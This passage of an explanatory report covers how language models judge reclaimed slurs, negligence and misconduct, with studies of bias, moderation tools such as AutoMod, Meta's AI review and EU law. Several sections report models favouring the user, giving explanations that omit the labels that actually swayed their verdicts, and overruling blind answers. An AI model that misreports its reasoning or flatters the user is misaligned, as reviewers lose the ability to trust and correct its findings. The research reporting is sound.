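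WildGuard made the most extreme errors, flagging every reclaimed use of a slur as harmful. Its developers built it mainly to check what people ask chatbots, so these errors are stronger evidence against using it on social media posts than against the tool itself. LlamaGuard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the f-word and n-word at high rates, although its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, and friends who use these words affectionately are doing neither.

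Chance and Chang conclude that moderation systems perform worst on the language of Black communities. If they are right, the problem would add to the prejudice against African American English that Hofmann and colleagues found in models up to GPT-4. But human annotators also agreed least about the n-word and most about the b-word. Unreliable labels pull kappa towards zero however good the model is, so some of the difference in kappa between the slurs may come from the labels.

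The labels have two further problems. First, the annotators could describe a use as pride, as friendship within the group or as neither, and Chance and Chang counted "neither" as derogatory. A man who reports that somebody called him the f-word is expressing neither pride nor friendship, so a model that recognised his post as harmless could be marked wrong for calling it reclaimed. Second, 141 of the 300 posts come from DynaHate, a collection of texts that people wrote to fool hate-speech detectors. Nobody used these slurs in a real conversation, so the annotators were judging the purpose of an imaginary author.

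### Did information about the speaker help?

The annotators had an advantage over the models because their question told them to suppose that the post's author belonged to the community, while the basic prompt did not. Chance and Chang also tried a longer prompt that added this assumption and definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory". For ShieldGemma, which scores posts against a written policy, they instead added a statement that reclaimed language does not break the rules. WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3 could not take such instructions.

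The additions raised F1, the combined score used earlier for prosecutors' decisions, by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma. They lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama, whose changed answers were more often wrong than right.

A higher F1 does not show that a model has become better at recognising purpose. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but a program that labelled every slur as reclaimed would have scored about 0.74 on these posts. ShieldGemma mainly became more lenient. Its estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the falls were almost the same, at 0.15 and 0.13. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, both with the longer prompt, were right more often than a program that always answered "reclaimed".

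Models also chose among eight descriptions of how the slur was used, including quotation, counter-speech and sarcasm. These descriptions are closer to the distinctions in the table of five posts. Random guessing would be right about 12.5% of the time.

| Model | Correct with basic prompt | Correct with longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% |
| Omni-Moderation | 30% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25% | 41% |
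| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 30% |
| WildLlama 7B | 28% | 5% |

Definitions helped most models here, but even the best result was wrong more often than right. People also find these categories difficult, so perfect agreement is unrealistic. WildLlama did worse than chance because it gave almost every post one of the same three descriptions.

The models' explanations changed more consistently than their decisions. With the longer prompt, they repeated words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", and referred less to details of the post, such as emojis or a playful tone. A moderator who read these explanations might think the model had applied the policy carefully when it had mostly restated it.

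This doesn't show how much knowing who the speaker is helps on its own, because the longer prompt also added the definitions. A better test would give a model the same post twice and change only whether the author belongs to the group. The test would also need real information about authors. A platform that assumed every author was gay would protect the friends' caption but misread the stranger's reply.

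Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Personified*, varied one piece of context at a time, using older models. When the prompt named the country a post came from, FlanT5-XXL, an open Google model, agreed more often with annotators from each of the five countries tested. The results for GPT-3.5 were less consistent, and it agreed more with annotators in the United States, Britain and Australia than with those in South Africa and Singapore. Telling the models what percentage of people had called a post hateful also influenced their answers. Such figures could help a model reflect a community's view, but they would also let a group of users get a harmless post removed by reporting it together.

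Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, found that a human reviewer's objection can also make a model abandon a correct verdict.

### What Twitch blocked

Chance and Chang tested models without a platform's settings and procedures, whereas Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, a machine-learning tool that Twitch offers streamers. AutoMod picks out suspicious chat messages and passes them to the streamer's moderators. In December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers set up streams that nobody else could see and sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. They turned on all the discrimination filters and usually set them to the strictest level.

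| Source of comments | Hateful comments blocked | Harmless comments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (social media posts) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool detectors) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (written by GPT-3, mostly without slurs) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (Twitter posts with indirect hate) | 6% | 3% |
| All comments | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod missed most of the hateful comments, including four in five of the SBIC posts that every annotator had called offensive. On DynaHate it did no better than chance, blocking hateful and harmless comments equally often. Stricter settings made little difference. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, it blocked 5.3% of hateful comments at the lowest active level and 6.4% at the highest.

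To find out what AutoMod was responding to, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive posts that it had missed and replaced each group's name with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Blocking the new versions was correct, since Twitch bans hateful slurs, but the original posts had also expressed contempt.

For the opposite test, the researchers chose 20 sensitive words or phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o use them in harmless sentences that were educational, neutral or empowering. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Examples included "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way", a message telling a gay relative that they were still family, a description of a group of women as "strong independent bitches", and a call to teach people about the dangers of the terrorist group ISIS.

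The researchers deliberately chose words likely to trigger AutoMod, so the test does not show that it blocks nine in ten harmless messages in ordinary chat. It blocked only 9% of the harmless SBIC posts. Human moderators can release messages that AutoMod holds, and streamers can allow particular words. But a supportive message held during a fast-moving stream may not appear until the conversation has moved on.

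AutoMod also appears to judge each message by itself. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful comments when the researchers sent them alone, and the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless ones. This is a weak test of whether it uses context, because the harmless comments were unrelated and should not have changed how anyone judged the hateful ones. A better test would send the same slur after a friendly exchange and after a quarrel.

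No human moderators judged the messages under the same conditions, so the audit does not show how much better people would have done. Shukla and colleagues compared AutoMod with seven language models, which received Twitch's written rules and 10,000 of the comments. The language models caught more of the hateful comments and had better overall scores, but the researchers tested only AutoMod on the harmless sentences. A language model would probably catch more indirect hatred than AutoMod, but the results for reclaimed slurs suggest that it could still remove many harmless uses.

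### Who makes these decisions in 2026?

Meta is the best-documented case of a large platform handing such decisions to language models. In March 2026 it announced "more advanced AI systems" for moderation across its apps, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). By June, the company said AI was doing half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) adds that Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review for some types of content by the end of the year.

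Meta's language models handle half of the requests that would otherwise have gone to human reviewers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). These requests are more likely to include posts that simpler programs could not settle. They are not half of all moderation, because Meta had already automated much of it before it used language models. People usually still handle users' appeals.

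In November, Meta said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. But according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), employees told the *Guardian* that the systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. They also described "skeleton teams" of human reviewers, some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

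Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages. A system that is better at finding obvious violations could have a lower overall error rate while being worse at recognising satire or a reclaimed slur. Meta would need to publish separate error rates for those cases to show that its models can judge purpose, including how often it wrongly removes harmless posts, and explain how it decided which answers were correct.

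People still have the final say in the few cases that reach the Oversight Board. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 2026), the Board announced research into how platforms can use language models for moderation while respecting free expression and other human rights.

Human moderators' past decisions can also shape automated moderation. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta switched from Google's Gemini to its own model, which it trained on human moderators' decisions. A model trained this way can learn the moderators' mistakes along with their judgment. It also needs new examples as slang changes and communities reclaim other words, but Meta now employs fewer people who could provide them.

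## Which safeguards are proposed, and which have been tested?

Safeguards for using a model to help judge fault can change the case file it reads, how it is questioned, or what people do with its answer. In tests so far, removing misleading information from the file has generally worked more reliably than telling the model to ignore it. The law mostly requires human involvement at some point in the process instead.

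### Withholding the outcome

Legal scholars proposed hiding outcomes from jurors long before language models assisted with legal decisions. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 students a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. Hiring an operator to watch the bridge each winter would cost $100,000 and could prevent a $1 million flood, so under the Hand formula it was worth doing only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. When the evidence was presented as a planning hearing, 24% of students wanted to hire the operator. When nearly the same evidence was presented as a trial after a flood, 57.7% held the city liable for not hiring one.

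A third group heard the trial with added instructions to beware of hindsight and to think about how events could have turned out differently, and 56.0% of them still held the city liable. The instructions clearly did not eliminate hindsight bias, though with about 25 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Courts can instead split a trial, so that jurors decide who was at fault before they hear about the injuries. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) describes an experiment in which jurors who heard only about the defendant's conduct found it less negligent than jurors who also heard about the harm. In a federal district in Illinois that allowed split trials, defendants won more than half of them but only about a third of ordinary trials. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because different kinds of case may have ended up in split trials.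 Even in a split trial, jurors know that somebody is suing and can guess that something went wrong.

Withholding the outcome is easier with a model than with a person, because a new conversation contains only what the user puts into it. Jhang found that one sentence telling recent models to set the outcome aside removed the hindsight shift in their probability estimates. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that people who already knew an outcome also lowered their estimates when asked for a foresight judgment. But neither result concerns judgments of negligence or blame, which can become harsher after a bad outcome even when the probability estimate does not rise, so withholding the outcome may still be needed.

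The same precaution would suit staff appraisals. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions in cases that differed only in the final sentence, which gave the outcome. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. A score of 5 or below meant insufficient performance.

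However, hiding the outcome sometimes means hiding evidence. Wittlin argues that the outcome is relevant whenever one side's story makes it more likely than the other's does. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, a police officer shot a driver who, the officer said, had reached quickly into his coat. The driver turned out to be unarmed. Most of the appeal judges held that the jury should not hear this, because the officer could not have known it. The dissenters thought it could help the jury decide what movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer.

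An investigator can keep most of both benefits by first deciding what was foreseeable and then revealing the outcome to help resolve a specific factual dispute. *Beyond Individual Fault*, a framework for medical liability in obstetrics and gynaecology, proposes a similar order for human reviewers. They would first reconstruct what information the clinician had, how uncertain it was and what the reasonable alternatives were, and then consider whether the clinician fell short.

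### Removing identity details

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared telling a model to ignore race and gender with removing that information. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B made 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Each decision had eight versions that stated the person's race and gender, and one blind version that did not.

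The table shows how far the models' answers were, on average, from their own answers to the blind version, measured in log-odds of "yes". A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the researchers told the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
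| Consider only this redacted copy (after the full version) | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The instructions reduced some differences between groups, but they also changed the models' overall tendency to answer yes. The figures don't measure how many decisions changed, since the log-odds of a nearly certain answer can shift a lot without changing the answer.

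Sending the redacted case to a fresh copy of the model, in a new conversation, did work. When Christian and Mazor gave the copy's answer to the original model, the original usually adopted it. Its answers were then closer to the blind answers than they had been with no intervention, and they no longer significantly favoured any group.

The models were much worse at arranging this themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, they queried a fresh copy in only 24% to 30% of cases, and GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of its requests. An employer would do better to have separate software redact the file and to use the blind answer directly, so that the model with access to the person's identity cannot overrule it.

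A model can also favour the person who is asking. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, including workplace conflicts, with an account from each side. They showed the model both accounts and changed only which one the user called "my side" and which came first. Both models tested favoured the user on average, and telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party. For a manager asking about their own quarrel, it would be sensible to start a new conversation and call the parties "Person D" and "Person Q", which removes the label showing whose side is the user's.

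Deleting names and pronouns leaves other signs of identity, such as dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found that language models showed prejudice against a dialect even when prompts never mentioned race. Rewriting a statement in standard English would remove the dialect but could change what the speaker meant. In moderation, signs of identity are sometimes worth keeping because they can help show that a slur is reclaimed.

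### Do warnings and debiasing instructions work?

The results vary with the bias, the task and the model. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debiasing prompts on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The prompts made the models much less likely to choose the first option in a list, improving a measure of independence from position by 40.5%. They also raised accuracy by 5.9% on questions that invite social stereotypes. But accuracy fell by 4.4% on a group of judgment biases that includes anchoring (the pull of a number seen earlier) and sunk costs (the reluctance to abandon something already paid for). *CogBias* did not test hindsight bias, so it provides no direct evidence on whether a warning would help or backfire there.

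Huang and colleagues also tried changing the internal activity of the two open models. This reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%, but random changes worked almost as well. Correcting judgment biases this way lowered Qwen's score on general ability tests by 19 points. As with layer patching, some of the apparent improvement may come from disrupting the model rather than removing a particular bias.

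In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested how an earlier score affects a model's grading. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note that the text was a revision and had previously received a low score, which the researchers had drawn at random. The note led seven of the eight models to give lower grades. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41.

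Two remedies were tested on one of the texts with GPT-4.1, and neither helped. The model's grade fell by 0.43 points without a remedy, by 0.46 when it was warned to disregard the earlier score, and by 0.63 when it had to analyse each criterion separately before grading.

The warning worked better on a task closer to content moderation, in which GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories, one of them for prohibited content. On 219 messages, a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% with or without the wrong label. But on another set of messages, which an older program had actually misclassified, showing the old label reduced the share that GPT-4.1 corrected from 30% to 23%, despite the warning. Leaving out the earlier verdict is safer than asking a model to disregard it.

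*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) comes closer to testing the problem of luck. Nakayashiki gave 11 late-2026 models the record of a task in which the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from the failure, and a fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and chose a tool for the next run. The fresh sessions chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note, even though they could see hundreds of earlier results for both tools.

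Adding three sentences that told the writer to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced the figure to 7.5%. A different instruction, which did not depend on whether the run had failed and let the writer say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 were among the six models that let bad luck affect later choices, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed little or no effect. In half of the cases, the record did not rule out a continuing fault, so switching tools after a failure was sometimes reasonable. The experiment involved no person to blame, but firms write similar lessons after accidents, and if an accident report has no option to say "nothing needs to change", a firm could end up making a rule in response to bad luck.

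According to Wittlin, asking people to consider alternative outcomes has reduced hindsight bias most consistently when they had to write the alternatives out or estimate their probability. One or two alternatives are probably enough, since people who had to think of many became *more* biased, perhaps because the difficulty of coming up with them made them seem far-fetched. *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* tested two methods on 157 American state judges. One method brought the judges' ratings of an auditor back to about the level of judges who had not learned the outcome.

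### One complaint, step by step

Take the manager who delayed a repair on an engineer's advice, and suppose that the part's failure the next day hurt a worker. To decide whether she was negligent, her employer could use a model as follows:

1. *Cut the file at the moment she decided.* Remove the failure, the injury and everything people wrote because of them. Add the records of similar parts, including those that held.
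2. *Remove irrelevant identity details.* Delete her name and gender, but keep her training and experience, which affect what she should have known.
3. *Ask about each element in a separate conversation.* What did she know about the wear? How likely was a failure, given that information? What would a reasonable manager have done, considering the cost of replacing the part? Have the model quote its evidence, and save the answers.
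4. *Reveal the outcome.* Now ask whether the delay caused the injury, and whether such an early failure casts doubt on anyone's account of the inspection. If an earlier answer changes, the model has to identify the fact that changed it.
5. *Run the case again with one detail changed,* several times for each version, and report every result.

Some evidence supports asking about elements separately. The lawyer-agent system that Jeong and Lee tested became much less accurate when they removed its separate legal stages. But Kapetanovic and colleagues found that going through criteria in turn does not protect a model from misleading information still in its input. The first two steps therefore have to come before the third.

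The last step is a paired-case audit. The table shows invented results for 20 runs of each version.

| Version of the file | Runs that found negligence |
|---|---|
| Redacted, ending before the failure | 6 of 20 |
| Adds that the part failed the next day | 13 of 20 |
| Adds that the part held for a month | 5 of 20 |
| Adds a woman's name | 6 of 20 |
| Adds a man's name | 7 of 20 |
| Engineer warned that the part could fail within days | 18 of 20 |

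Telling the model about the failure more than doubled its findings of negligence, a change that is unlikely to be chance in 20 runs. The employer should therefore rely on the redacted version. The one extra finding against a man doesn't show that the model treats men and women differently. To test that, the employer would need to repeat the comparison on many complaints, as Sharma and colleagues did with Reddit posts. The audit also needs a version with a change that should affect the findings, such as the engineer's warning, because otherwise a model that ignored the facts completely would pass.

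The split in the redacted version is also useful because it suggests that the case is close. If the employer ran the model only once, it would get a confident answer in one direction or the other and no sign of this. Agreement between runs is less informative, because 20 runs of one model can all make the same mistake.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) proposes measuring how much irrelevant changes move a model's score, then adding enough random noise to limit their influence. That could make sense for ranking thousands of chatbot answers, but an employee could fairly object to random noise in a finding of negligence. For a single complaint, the measurement is more useful than the noise, because an employer should not rely on a verdict that irrelevant details can change. The method also aims only for the verdict the model would have given without the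 bias, which may still be wrong.

Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, but apparently not the whole sequence on disciplinary or legal files.

### Can a reviewer rely on the model's reasons?

A manager or judge who checks a model's work will usually read its explanation. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether explanations reveal what influenced a verdict. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better of two answers to a question, or of two short stories, and gave a brief reason. The researchers added labels about who wrote each text or when, then swapped the labels.

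On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when labels dated it to 2025 and the other answer to 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. The date is somewhat relevant, since an answer from 1950 may be outdated. But no explanation from either model mentioned a label, and the explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

A reviewer who read those reasons would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, if a model blames the manager because the part failed, its explanation may mention only her duty to inspect it, and every sentence could be true. This problem is not unique to models, since the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment also left sympathy out of their written reasons. With a model, though, the reviewer can remove the suspected influence from the case and run it again.

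Requiring a model to record its evidence before judging may help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare pairs of summaries, mostly paraphrases with the same content, under labels that misstated who had written them. When the researchers revealed the true labels, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Asking the models to consider four criteria hardly reduced this. When the models had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone, they changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

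Some of the improvement arose because models using locked notes usually called the two summaries equal, which left fewer preferences for a label to reverse. A tie was often the right answer in this test, but a tribunal cannot always declare one. Tapwal and colleagues also do not report margins of error. Still, the procedure resembles saving the answers about foreseeability before revealing the outcome, and a reviewer can check whether a quoted passage is in the file.

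Christian and Mazor's method leaves a similar record. A reviewer can see from the request exactly what information the fresh copy received, and can also see when the original model overruled its answer. In the 60 disputes, both models tended to accept the blind verdict more often when it favoured the user.

### Does it matter who sees the verdict first?

Few experiments directly test how people review a model's finding of fault. The nearest evidence concerns verdicts by other people. Kamin and Rachlinski describe a 1990 study by Bodenhausen in which students read case summaries that included the jury's decision, and that decision heavily influenced how culpable they thought the defendant was. Some deference was reasonable, since a jury hears more evidence than a summary contains. A model given the same file as the reviewer has no such advantage, so the same deference to its finding would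 be less justified.

Reviewers may also accept a model's finding to protect themselves from blame. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* describes an experiment in which lay people acted as jurors and physicians as experts. Both groups considered a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice about a dose, and rated whether a reasonably careful practitioner could have done the same. If following the advice protects doctors from blame, as the title indicates, managers may expect the same protection when they accept a model's finding of misconduct. Rejecting the finding would then feel risky even when it was wrong.

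Replacing the human with a second model does not solve the problem, because the model can be swayed by an earlier judgment. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model checked whether software had moved 200 rows of data. It confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but failed the work because a note from a supposed expert called it faulty. The score was 0.70 with the note and 0.99 without it. Kapetanovic and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of an older program's errors when it could not see the program's label and 11% when it could.

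A second reviewer, whether a person or a model, should therefore record a finding before seeing the first reviewer's. This takes longer because the second reviewer has to read the file, not just the model's summary. A person who has written down a verdict may also be reluctant to change it, even when the model has noticed something important. For serious accusations, a third person could settle disagreements without being told which finding came from the model.

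### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act lists some court and workplace uses of AI as high-risk. These include systems that help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, and systems that employers use to decide on dismissals or evaluate workers' behaviour. Content moderation is not on the list. Developers of high-risk systems will have to test and document them and make it possible for a person to oversee and override them. The Act specifically mentions the danger that people will rely on a system too much. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

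Until then, data protection law is the main European limit on automated decisions about individual workers. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. When it allows such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Having a person make the final decision may not be enough to avoid the restriction. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An employer who nearly always accepts a model's finding of misconduct could face the same argument.

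Guidance for judges focuses on responsibility. Guidance from the judiciary of England and Wales, updated in October 2025, says judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name. Interim guidance for US federal courts, issued in July 2025, cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI. Neither document replaces the legal definitions of mental states, so a judge who consults a model must still apply the right definition without its help.

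Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms other than small ones must let users appeal the removal of a post, and cannot decide the appeal by automated means alone. The Act is also the only one of these laws that requires a decision-maker to consider intent in a case of this kind. Before suspending someone who frequently posts clearly illegal content, a platform must consider the person's intention if it can identify it.

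| Rule | Main safeguard | Does it address how to judge intent? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Testing, documentation and human oversight | No |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Limits on solely automated decisions, with a route to a human | No |
| Guidance for judges | The judge remains responsible | No, it leaves this to existing law |
| Digital Services Act | Appeals that are not solely automated | It requires platforms to consider intent before some suspensions, but gives no method |

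An employer could satisfy a requirement for human review by having a manager read the model's verdict and reasons, but the manager might never discover that the verdict depended on whether an accident happened. The AI Act's testing duties could expose this problem only if the developer tests the same case with a different outcome.
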